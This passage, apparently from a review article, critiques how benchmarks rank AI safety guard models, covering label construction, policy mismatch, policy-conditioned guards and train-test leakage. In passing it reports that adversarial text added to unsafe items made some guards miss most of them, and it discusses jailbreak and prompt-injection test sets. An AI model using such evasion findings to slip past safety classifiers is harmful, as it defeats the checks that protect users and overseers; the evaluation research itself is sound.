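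The Qwen team used guard models, rather than people, to decide which texts were controversial. It split its 1.19 million training examples into two halves and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples, which make a guard more permissive, and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair of guards then labelled the half it hadn't seen, and a text became "controversial" if their verdicts conflicted. The label therefore marks texts close to Qwen's own line between safe and unsafe, which aren't necessarily the ones people would argue about.

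On some benchmarks, the choice of mode matters as much as it does in Harsh and colleagues' results. The next table shows F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and its rank against seven guards from other makers.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 (8) | 81.3 (2) |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 (6) | 82.8 (1) |
| Aegis | 91.4 (1) | 76.0 (4) |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 (3) | 82.5 (3) |
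| RTP-LX, English prompts | 92.1 (3) | 74.8 (6) |

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, where a comparable three-label version scored 66.2 in one mode and 80.9 in the other. On Aegis 2.0, the two-label version scored slightly higher than the three-label version did in either mode.

The technical report's headline average for the 8-billion-parameter guard is 90.0 over seven sets of English prompts, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a multilingual guard. But that average uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. With one mode throughout, the guard averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. An operator might reasonably choose a mode to suit its own rules, but it couldn't use the test labels to choose.

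Rival makers can make the opposite choice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard from Astroware AI, gives only strict-mode scores for Qwen3Guard. HaloGuard's smaller version leads the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 4.7 points on the same seven benchmarks. The lead would be 0.9 points against Qwen's own best-mode average.

The third label, "controversial", also affects the reversal between Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. HiveTrace measured an F1 of 66.1 for the small Qwen guard on OpenAI Moderation, and so did Lek and colleagues. That is close to its strict-mode score of 66.5 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, so both teams probably counted "controversial" as unsafe. In loose mode, it scores 77.6, only 2 points behind Llama Guard 3, and it leads by 24 points on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3's large lead on OpenAI Moderation therefore depends mostly on how the evaluators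 counted "controversial".

### A different winner for each measure

Qwen3Guard leads only on recall in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, even when "controversial" is always counted as unsafe. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 has the highest F1 (0.761) and accuracy (73.4%). ShieldGemma 2B has the highest precision (82.2%) but misses 55% of the harmful texts.

Because recall ignores false alarms, a guard that flagged every text would rank first by recall, and its F1 of 0.71 would be higher than those of eight of the 14 guards. PoliteGuard, a small politeness classifier from Intel, comes close to flagging at random. On the collection that includes harmless texts, it flags 61% of the harmful texts and 54% of the harmless ones. It still ranks ninth by recall, ahead of ShieldGemma 2B and Llama Guard 4 12B.

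### What the benchmark's labels measure

Harsh and colleagues kept only texts in eight categories, including violence, threats, harassment and profanity. They removed others, such as cybercrime and copyright requests.

| Source | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 | Automatic toxicity score |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | Human annotators |
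| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 | All harmful by design |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | All harmful by design |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies every harmless text and 73% of the harmful ones. It is a 2020 collection of sentence openings from the web, made to test whether language models continue them offensively. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated each opening and its original continuation on several scales. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two ratings on each of seven scales and labelled the text unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5.

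This method can give a text a label that doesn't fit the part the guard is given. Suppose an opening scores 0.2 for insult, its continuation scores 0.9, and every other scale is low. The average is 0.55, so the benchmark counts the text as harmful. An opening that scores 0.8 with a continuation at 0.1 averages 0.45 and counts as harmless. The study evaluates prompts only, so the guards probably never received the continuations.

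The cut-off also falls where the scores are most concentrated. Lowering it to 0.4 would relabel 29% of the RealToxicityPrompts texts, and raising it to 0.6 would relabel 27%. Hu dealt with a similar problem in ToxiGen by leaving out every statement that people had scored 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. This makes the labels more trustworthy but the test easier.

A benchmark built mostly on toxicity scores favours guards that react to rude language. Two of the three smallest models in the comparison, EthicalEye and PoliteGuard, do well on such language. Both are encoders, an older kind of language model that labels text but doesn't generate it. The table gives recall by category.

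| Guard | Profanity | Harassment | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicalEye (0.27B) | 92% | 90% | 19% |
| PoliteGuard (0.11B) | 83% | 84% | 40% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 76% | 78% | 98% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 56% | 70% | 97% |
| MD-Judge (7B) | 43% | 57% | 99% |

EthicalEye, a toxicity detector, has the third-highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts but the second-lowest on BeaverTails. It catches only seven of the 103 HarmBench requests, which tend to be dangerous but politely worded. The third encoder, MetaHateBERT, detects hate speech and does badly on every source, so being a small encoder doesn't guarantee good results.

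*HaloGuard 1.0* leaves RTP-LX out of its tests for a related reason. It argues that an insult typed at a chatbot isn't a request for harmful help, and that the guard is right to score it near zero. A guard built to catch such requests would probably do badly on RealToxicityPrompts too, however well it recognises them.

### When the labels share features with the guards

In psychology, criterion contamination occurs when the standard used to judge a test is influenced by something other than what it is supposed to represent. If that influence also affects the test, the test and the standard will agree for the wrong reason. Incorporation bias, a term from medicine, is the special case in which the test itself helps determine the correct answer. For example, a blood test will look accurate if doctors use its result to decide who is ill.

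*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) applies these ideas to guards and gives an example from research on depression. Programs predicted patients' depression scores from recorded interviews. They were more accurate when they used the diagnostic interview that had also produced the scores. That advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the predictions with the patients' separate self-reports.

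Xiao also shows that a detector can rank every text perfectly by a substitute label and still have an AUROC anywhere from 0 to 1 for the behaviour that matters. How closely the two labels are related can be measured only on texts that carry both.

Perspective API isn't among the 14 guards, so the comparison by Harsh and colleagues has no incorporation bias in the strict sense. Criterion contamination is more plausible, because a toxicity detector and a toxicity scorer may respond to the same words. EthicalEye's results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if RealToxicityPrompts contains a lot of abuse that people would agree is harmful and EthicalEye is good at finding it. Human labels for a sample of those texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

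### Two checks of the ranking

Harsh and colleagues anticipated the objection that their cut-off or their mix of sources decides the ranking. They repeated the analysis with five cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Share of texts counted as harmful | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard |
| 0.4 | 79% | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3Guard |
| 0.5 | 55% | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron |
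| 0.6 | 32% | Qwen3Guard | DynaGuard |
| 0.7 | 24% | Qwen3Guard | Granite Guardian |

Qwen3Guard, Nemotron and WildGuard have the highest recall at every cut-off. The lower ranks are less stable, with PoliteGuard falling from fourth at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. Four different guards rank first by F1, partly because F1 depends on the share of harmful texts. The researchers justify their cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but all of their top five guards have a higher F1 at 0.4.

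All five sets of labels apply different cut-offs to the same automatic score. If Perspective API gives a polite threat a score of 0.1, the text counts as harmless at every cut-off.

Splitting the benchmark by source is a better check, because people labelled BeaverTails, one of its sources. Harsh and colleagues say the guards rank in a consistent order across sources, except for the encoders. The rank correlation (ρ) between recall on RealToxicityPrompts and recall on BeaverTails, calculated from their figures, is 0.65 for all 14 guards. Without the three encoders it is 0.94, so their claim holds up well for the 11 larger guards.

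But this agreement could come from how readily each guard flags text. Among the same 11 guards, those that catch more of the harmful BeaverTails texts also tend to wrongly flag more of the harmless web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts (recall and false-positive rate correlate at 0.98). A ranking by recall would stay stable across sources even if the guards differed only in their thresholds. We can't rule this out using the BeaverTails texts, because the researchers kept only the harmful ones.

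### An unexplained result on StrongREJECT

Qwen3Guard's StrongREJECT result is hard to reconcile with its others. The 4-billion-parameter guard catches all 103 HarmBench requests but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, a recall of 0.55. This ranks it 11th of 14, while five guards catch all 154. In HiveTrace's comparison, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 0.98 on StrongREJECT++, the translated set, and ranks first among the seven guards with full results.

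Several things differ between the two runs:

- The guards differ in size. On the other attack sets for which Oblakov and colleagues report both versions, however, their recall is within about 0.03.
- Harsh and colleagues used only the requests about violence, sexual content, and hate or harassment. They removed those about non-violent crime, illegal goods and disinformation.
- StrongREJECT++ covers five languages, and some of its wording may differ from the original requests.
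- Both teams left out texts for which a guard gave no usable verdict, so either figure may cover fewer texts than the full set.
- The software that read the verdicts may have handled "controversial" differently, or contained an error.

The published figures don't show which of these matters, and more than one could. The low score hardly affects the overall ranking, since catching the other 70 requests would raise Qwen3Guard's total recall by less than 0.2 points.

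### Relabelled test sets

If faulty labels distort a ranking, correcting them should change it. The clearest published example is in *GuardReasoner* (2025), which introduces a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers sampled prompts on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the original labels, and three annotators relabelled them with access to the guard's verdict and explanation. The table gives F1 on OpenAI Moderation before and after the corrections.

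| Guard | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.7 (1) | 77.7 (5) |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 76.8 (2) | 77.8 (4) |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 72.0 (3) | 83.4 (1) |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 71.9 (4) | 79.1 (3) |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 70.1 (5) | 80.5 (2) |

Llama Guard 3 drops from first to last. The order changes much less on the average over six prompt benchmarks, where GuardReasoner 1B passes GPT-4o and the others keep their places.

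The method strongly favours GuardReasoner, though. The annotators reviewed only its apparent errors, and with two possible labels, every correction turns one of those errors into a correct answer. Suppose, for example, that a test has 20 wrong labels. Guard A classifies ten of those texts correctly, and guard B the other ten. Correcting all 20 labels would give each guard ten right answers. But if annotators review only A's apparent errors, they correct only the ten labels on the texts A classified correctly. A then scores 20 out of 20 on these texts and B scores zero.

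Showing annotators the guard's explanation adds incorporation bias, because the guard being tested then influences the labels used to score it. Some of the original labels may well be wrong, but this experiment can't show that Llama Guard 3 should rank last.

HaloGuard's developers checked 1,420 of their own guard's failures against the written rules they had used to build its training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that 51.5% were labelling mistakes. The developers blamed the label for 77% of the harmful texts the guard had supposedly missed, but for only 3% of its false alarms. One text they relabelled as safe asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". The corrections raise the smaller guard's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953, but the developers didn't rescore any rival, so there is no corrected ranking. A label that conflicts with HaloGuard's rules may also be correct under the benchmark's own rules.

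*CourtGuard* (2026) is more cautious about calling such cases mistakes. Its audit of disputed ToxicChat labels attributes most of the disagreement to differing aims and messy real conversations rather than isolated annotator errors. For example, when a chatbot refuses a jailbreak attempt, the exchange is harmful if the label describes the user's intent but harmless if it describes the reply.

GuardZoo, the benchmark in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, avoids favouring one guard in this way because its makers relabelled every text. Three models from different companies labelled the texts independently. They agreed on both the verdict and the harm category for 20,133 texts, and people decided the other 12,327. Without further training, Qwen3Guard 8B has an F1 of 80.2 on the new labels, ShieldGemma 9B has 75.6 and Llama Guard 3 8B has 69.9. The paper doesn't report these guards'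 scores on the same texts with the old labels, so it's unclear whether relabelling changed their order.

A fairer test would draw texts at random, including those where every guard's output matches the existing label. Annotators would relabel them without seeing any guard's output, and the evaluators would then score all the guards under both the old and new labels.

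## Test sets written to different policies

Even error-free labels follow only one policy on what counts as unsafe, so a guard that follows a different policy will disagree with some of them without being wrong by its own standard. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses test items built from more than 150 published policies, so its results show how guards' ranks change from one set of rules to another. The benchmark was first released as Poly-Guard and is separate from the multilingual guard PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

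### From a written rule to a pair of test items

An AI agent collected the policy documents, including Instagram's rules, bar associations' guidance for lawyers and the EU AI Act. Language models then extracted each explicit prohibition, split compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the resulting rules, over 1,000 in total, into risk categories.

For a social media rule, a model with little or no safety training wrote ten posts that break it, some openly and some by implication. A second prompt asked for a safe version of each unsafe text, with as few changes as possible, so that its purpose became protective. For an invented rule against selling fake reviews, the unsafe post might be "Message me for fifty five-star reviews, cheap", and the safe one "Report anyone who offers you fifty five-star reviews, cheap". The two share a topic and most of their words, so a guard that reacts to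 vocabulary alone will get one wrong.

For finance and law, the team generated five malicious and five harmless requests per rule, then reworded only the malicious ones so that they seemed to serve a good purpose. This makes the malicious requests harder to detect, but a guard could also score higher just by flagging reassuring language.

### Nineteen guards in eight domains

The table gives F1 for eight of the 19 guards in five of the eight domains, with ranks among all 19 in brackets. The social media figures are averages over three kinds of platform. LLM Guard runs on GPT-4o.

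| Guard | Social media | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 77.2 (1) | 85.9 (3) | 71.0 (3) | 49.0 (8) | 83.9 (6) |
| WildGuard | 75.4 (2) | 86.5 (2) | 76.4 (2) | 55.0 (5) | 80.2 (9.5) |
| MD-Judge 2 | 75.0 (3) | 76.9 (5) | 65.6 (5) | 56.5 (4) | 89.1 (1) |
| Aegis Defensive | 73.8 (4) | 75.4 (6) | 52.1 (8) | 63.5 (3) | 85.6 (4) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.2 (5) | 90.4 (1) | 80.2 (1) | 63.8 (2) | 85.0 (5) |
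| Granite Guardian 5B | 69.1 (6) | 85.0 (4) | 66.8 (4) | 64.0 (1) | 87.7 (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.2 (7) | 58.5 (9) | 56.6 (7) | 39.0 (11) | 83.5 (7) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 55.4 (10) | 64.6 (7) | 62.2 (6) | 51.0 (6) | 88.0 (2) |

The six best guards on social media rank in exactly the reverse order on code. If the six guards were ranked at random in each domain, at least one of the 28 pairs of domains would show an exact reversal only about 4% of the time. But the top three on code are within half a point of each other, so the exact reversal is partly luck. Across all 19 guards, however, the correlation between social media and code is +0.79, because several guards do badly on both.

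Kang and colleagues suggest that the Granite Guardian models do well in finance, education and human resources because IBM trained them on business-like text. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The code column is less informative than it looks. If half the items are harmful, as the pairing implies, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. None of the 19 guards reaches that on code, and only four do on law.

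The ranking of guards also changes when an attacker adds text designed to fool them. Adding this text to unsafe items that five leading guards had all caught made Granite Guardian 5B miss 93% of them on average, while WildGuard missed only 20%.

### Newer versions of the same guard

The team also compared four versions of Llama Guard on 23 risk categories taken from Instagram's rules. Meta makes Llama Guard and owns Instagram, so the models were tested against rules from their own developer's platform. Average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for Llama Guard 4, with the largest gain on misinformation, from 0.05 to 0.69. But F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.78 with Llama Guard 3 and fell to 0.73 with Llama Guard 4. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more risks but can get worse at common ones.

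The drop on hate speech is small, and the wider coverage doesn't extend beyond social media. Llama Guard 2 scores higher than Llama Guard 4 in the other seven domains. The gap is widest on the EU AI Act (47.8 to 5.3) and the EU's privacy law, the GDPR (64.4 to 6.0). Some of Llama Guard 2's lead comes from flagging more. On law, it has a recall of 87%, but its precision works out to only 49%, about what random flagging would get on a balanced set.

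### One request under three policies

One of the team's sample prompts for the EU AI Act comes from the chief technology officer of a fictional start-up, who is building a system that rates citizens on their finances, social behaviour and community work, and wants help refining the algorithm. The label is "unsafe" because the Act prohibits social scoring. OpenAI's moderation scheme has no category for social scoring, so the same request is safe under that policy.

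Roblox, a games platform with many young users, has a third policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists its 25 categories, which include profanity, political figures and religious content. None of them clearly covers social scoring. The table adds an invented second request. The labels in the table are interpretations of the published categories, not official rulings.

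| Request | EU AI Act | Roblox | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine an algorithm that scores citizens | Unsafe | Probably safe | Safe |
| Write a senator's campaign slogan with a swear word in it | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |

The EU AI Act and Roblox's policy each prohibit some things that the other allows. Changing the threshold of a guard built for one therefore wouldn't make it fit the other, and neither would switching between strict and loose modes such as Qwen3Guard's.

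A guard can score much lower on a test written to a policy other than its own. Suppose a test labels 500 texts harmful and 500 harmless, but the guard's policy allows 100 of the harmful texts and prohibits 40 of the harmless ones. If the guard follows its own policy perfectly, its recall on the test is 0.80, its false-positive rate is 0.08 and its F1 is 0.85. A guard that follows the test's policy but gets one text in ten wrong in each group has an F1 of 0.90 and ranks higher.

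Roblox tested its own guard model, Roblox Guard, and six others on 2,872 examples that experts had labelled under Roblox's policy. Roblox Guard came first with an F1 of 79.6, and Llama Guard 3 8B came last with 3.5. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, Llama Guard 3 came second with 79.4 and Roblox Guard came last with 70.3. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.5.

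The developers also trained a version of their guard without the roughly 174,000 examples generated from Roblox's policy. This version's F1 on the Roblox test was 20.3, compared with 79.6 for the full version, and was lower than that of four of the six rival models. Roblox Guard's first place therefore depends on training on the policy behind the test.

Different categories can't fully explain Llama Guard 3's score of 3.5, though. About 45% of the violations in the Roblox test concern illegal goods, sexual content, terrorism or hate speech, and general-purpose guards cover most of these too. Roblox may apply stricter rules because its audience is young, or the test set-up may not have suited Llama Guard.

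### Finance, medicine and law

Some requests are recognizably harmful only to a reader who knows the field. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for ways to mislead people about that risk.

The team, from the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia: 989 from finance, 1,012 from medicine and 645 from law. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each term, and harmless ones came from the Wikipedia articles. Three language models then sorted the texts into harm categories. The researchers dropped any text that no two models put in the same category, even if all three considered it harmful. Experts in the three fields annotated a test set of 2,275 examples.

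ExpGuard, the guard trained on the rest of this data, beats WildGuard on the test set by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on replies. The test favors ExpGuard because the training and test prompts come from the same process. Choi and colleagues describe its results on eight public benchmarks only as competitive.

Even for a guard with specialist knowledge, the right label can depend on policy. One of their sample prompts asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event with different bookmakers. The dataset labels it harmful, although according to the accompanying explanation, such betting isn't always illegal and many platforms forbid it. A bookmaker might want a guard to flag this request, while a personal finance site might not. WildGuard could therefore be marked wrong on this prompt even if it interprets every term correctly.

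### How far labellers agree

Annotators also fill gaps in the rules differently. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues report agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.72 on whether a reply is a refusal, 0.55 on whether a prompt is harmful, and 0.50 on whether a reply is harmful. Judgments of harm depend on each annotator's threshold, while whether a chatbot refused is mostly a question of fact.

A kappa of 0.55 sounds worse for the final labels than it may be. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and each annotator independently mislabels a share q of them. Then

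kappa = (1 − 2q)²

so a kappa of 0.55 means that q is about 0.13. A majority of three annotators is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is about 0.046, or roughly 80 of the 1,725 items.

Random errors of this size would hardly affect a ranking. They multiply the gap in accuracy between two guards by 1 − 2 × 0.046 = 0.91, so a lead of 2 points becomes 1.8. Errors are more likely to change the ranking when labellers share a reading of the rules. A gap of one point is only 17 texts, so if most of the 80 doubtful labels match one guard's policy, they can easily put that guard ahead. A larger sample would not correct this, because the same labellers would read the rules the same way.

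Test sets can disagree because their labels follow different policies. ASSEBench, a collection of AI agents' recorded actions, has one set of human labels under a strict reading of the policy and another under a lenient one. The two sets differ on about 10% of the records in the safety part, according to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). A guard that applied the lenient reading perfectly would lose about ten points of accuracy on the strict labels, which is enough to change the order of closely matched guards.

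### Guards that take a policy at run time

One remedy is to give the guard the rules along with the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, and recent versions of IBM's Granite Guardian accept criteria written by the user. *OwlSight* (2026) supplied a custom rule to two such guards, as the policy in gpt-oss-safeguard's system prompt and as a custom category in Llama Guard 4's official template.

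Such guards strengthen the case that rankings on fixed labels are obsolete, because operators who can write their own policy have little reason to care how well a guard matches someone else's. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) found that WildGuard and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard nearly tied on ordinary safety benchmarks, with average F1 scores of 0.832 and 0.837. On tests with custom policies, WildGuard scored 0.688 and Aegis 2.0 scored 0.832. Those policies include bans on financial and tax advice, and some contradict the usual safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game.

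The researchers work at NVIDIA, but another of their results suggests that the gap is real and that WildGuard's training labels didn't cause it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard's data, and it matched WildGuard's 0.832 on the ordinary benchmarks and scored 0.845 on the custom policies. The base model or the format of the training examples is a more likely cause.

*SafePro* (2026) reports a larger gap on unsafe instructions given to AI agents in professional jobs. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B detected 50.5% of them using a policy written by the testers, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 10.9% using its built-in policy.

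### A score that depends on the policy's author

The SafePro result also shows the weakness of this argument. The testers wrote their policy to match the benchmark's own criteria for unsafe instructions, so gpt-oss-safeguard had a version of the scoring criteria and Qwen3Guard didn't. The comparison is fair for an operator who would write an equally good policy, but the gap might be much smaller with a vaguer one.

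Even the order of the rules can change a ranking. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave several models items from GuardSet-X together with a list of rules. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to follow users' policies, had the highest accuracy at 81.7%, ahead of the general model Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode at 77.3%. After the researchers shuffled the rules, DynaGuard-8B fell to 74.2% and Qwen3-4B came first with 77.7%.

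In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed only the rule that an unsafe text broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general model switched to "safe" on 82% of these texts, but DynaGuard did so on only 36%. With every rule removed, DynaGuard flagged very little, so it doesn't ignore the policy altogether. Having any rules in the policy seems to make it more likely to flag a text, even when the text breaks none of them. The researchers make a rival guard, so an independent repeat would be useful.

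Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording. Weng and colleagues tested five general models as judges of agents' actions, using rewritten policies that three annotators had certified as equivalent. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt was run again. For GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, the move changed no more verdicts than a rerun did. But switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 59% of its verdicts, all from "unsafe" to "safe". That is the right response to a different policy, and it means that the score depends heavily on who writes the policy.

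The ranking of guards that accept a policy also changes from one benchmark to another. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on its own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's makers built. The table gives each model's accuracy.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
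| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |

The order reverses completely, and each team's guard scores highest on that team's test. AdaptiveSafety contains agents' actions while DynaBench contains conversations, so the type of text may matter as much as the policies. A guard that can apply any policy may still do best on the kind of test its makers designed it for.

A better test would check whether a guard's verdict changes when the policy does. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this by pairing the same image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. A guard gets credit only if both verdicts are right. One that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero on these pairs even though half its verdicts are correct. Random guessing would score 25%. The same method would work for text, and adding several equivalent wordings of each policy would show how much a guard's score depends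 on phrasing.

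## Test texts that the guards have already seen

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each score highest on a test that their own makers built. A guard gets a more direct advantage if its training data contains texts from the test. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage raises scores only for guards that trained on those texts, so it can change the ranking even if no guard has become better at recognising harm.

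### Copies, near copies and shared sources

A copied test text appears word for word in the training data. A near copy differs slightly, for example because someone corrected a typo, cut the last sentence or put the same request inside a new role-play. Source overlap occurs when the training and test data come from the same original collection, so that they share topics, writing style and labelling rules even if no text is repeated. Copies help a guard in the way that seeing the exam paper in advance helps a pupil, while source overlap is more like having practised on old papers by the same examiner.

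*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish guard whose developers compared six Polish benchmarks with its training data before publishing any scores. The training data contained 899 of the 900 texts in a benchmark called PL-Guard and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. Both test sets had been added as ordinary data, and the developers think their careful labels made them attractive for training. They dropped these two benchmarks and reported results on the other four.

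### Three ways to search

The Baszta developers used exact matching, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. This method is fast and rarely produces a false match, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed. A more tolerant method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Containment is the share of a test text's n-grams that also occur in the training data.

The invented test text "How do I open a locked car door" contains six runs of three words and four runs of five.

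| Training text | Exact match | Three-word runs shared | Five-word runs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| how do i open a locked car door | Yes | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| How do I open my locked car door | No | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| What gets you into a car when the keys are inside | No | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Comment ouvrir une portière verrouillée | No | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

Changing "a" to "my" leaves half of the three-word runs intact but breaks every five-word run, so the result depends largely on the choice of n. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compares the training data of Tri-Guard, a guard for AI agents, with texts from two agent benchmarks at seven values of n from 1 to 13. The overlap is noticeable for short runs and zero at n = 10 and n = 13. The zeros are good evidence against long copied passages, but a near copy with one word in every ten changed would also give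 zero, as would an exact copy of the eight-word car question.

Filtering by very short runs removes too many texts, because unrelated texts share them. Oblakov and colleagues first filtered HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data by runs of four characters. That rule removed 92–96% of the candidate texts, so they switched to runs of three words.

Embedding search compares meaning instead of wording. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings match, with a maximum of 1. Choi and colleagues counted a text in ExpGuard's dataset as overlapping if its similarity to any text in another collection exceeded 0.9. By this measure, 5.1% of the dataset overlaps with WildGuard's and 18.6% with BeaverTails.

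An embedding search can find the paraphrase in the table, and the French version too if the embedding model handles both languages. But it may also match texts that aren't copies, such as a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject, which need opposite labels. When Oblakov and colleagues tried a stricter near-match rule, it removed too many of the harmless Russian texts they had paired with harmful ones.

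The measured overlap also depends on which text is embedded. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the nearest training example to each item in five agent benchmarks. When they compared only the users' instructions, the nearest example had a similarity below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of the items. When they compared only the tool descriptions, that share fell to 71% on R-Judge. Two file managers or two email tools have similar descriptions whoever writes them, so this overlap doesn't necessarily come from copying.

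### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

Oblakov and colleagues searched twice for overlap between training and test texts. While building the training data, they compared candidate texts with their four internal test sets, one of which is a copy of the Aegis 2.0 test set. After training, they compared 736,803 texts from the finished collection with every benchmark they had scored except one reserved set. To check that the second search worked, they planted test texts in the training data. Complete copies had a containment of 1, and copies with 20% cut off had at least 0.70.

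Four benchmarks had a noticeable overlap.

| Benchmark | Overlap | Effect of removing overlapping texts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | At least 27.1% | Recall of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 stays at 0.823 without exact matches, and drops to 0.809 with the strictest cut |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall drops from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |

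The ToxicChat figure covers all 10,166 prompts in the release, not just the 5,083 that the researchers used for scoring. For OpenAI Moderation, the overlap was only 0.4%.

Aegis 2.0 was one of the test sets that the researchers tried to keep out of the training data, but 176 of its 1,964 prompts remained there word for word, not counting greetings and other trivial matches. The stage that supplied most of the training data removed only exact matches of at least 40 characters, so shorter copies could get through.

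The second search could also miss overlap. It compared words within a single language, so it measured only 0.07% overlap for the English prompt-injection test, which is a translation of the Russian one. It couldn't recognise disguised texts either, such as those typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The team had made some of its disguised training examples from the Russian attacks, which is one reason why 27.1% is a minimum.

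### Why a large overlap can bring a small gain

Leakage can help only on texts that the guard would otherwise get wrong. Suppose HiveTraceGuard-Pro would classify 80% of the overlapping Aegis prompts correctly without having trained on them. Remembering their labels could then raise its accuracy on the whole test by at most 0.213 × 0.20, or 4.3 percentage points.

The actual gain may well be smaller. Removing 199 exact matches changed F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230. The strictest cut removed all 394 prompts with a containment of at least 50% and lowered F1 by 0.014. That drop may not come from leakage, since F1 also depends on the share of harmful texts. If the cut lowered that share from 54% to about 48%, F1 would fall by the same amount with no change in the guard's error rates.

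Leakage may still have raised a guard's score even if the score doesn't change when an auditor removes the leaked prompts, because those prompts may be harder than the rest. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 200 have leaked. A guard gets 82% of the other 800 right. It would get only 60% of the leaked prompts right without training on them, but training raises that to 82%. Its accuracy is 82% both before and after the auditor removes the leaked prompts. Without leakage, it would have been 77.6% on the full test.

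The S-Eval result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. All of its overlap with the training data is in one family of attacks, which put harmful requests inside publicly known jailbreak texts. HiveTraceGuard-Pro catches 99.6% of the attacks in that family and 78.4% of the others. Training on the jailbreak texts may have helped, but the family could also be easy for every guard. Removing the family changes the test, so the guards' scores would be comparable only if the evaluators rescored every guard without it.

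### What removal cannot undo

The Russian prompt-injection test contains 4,417 attacks, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses four. About 3,220 of the attacks have no measured overlap with the training data. Even if all four misses are in this group, the model's recall on the group is 0.999, so copied texts can't explain the high score.

Source overlap may still have raised the guard's score, because HiveTrace's team took training data from the same repository as the test. The guard could have learned the repository's recurring phrases and types of attack. Removing individual test texts doesn't remove that advantage, because the remaining texts come from the same repository. Oblakov and colleagues therefore warn against reading the 0.999 as an independent estimate of how the guard handles new attacks.

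HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall on the English translation is 0.88, about 12 points lower than in Russian. The gap could mean that the model had learned the Russian wording, or the two versions may simply differ in difficulty. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, which has no reported link to the repository, has an even larger gap, with recall of 0.894 in Russian and 0.73 in English.

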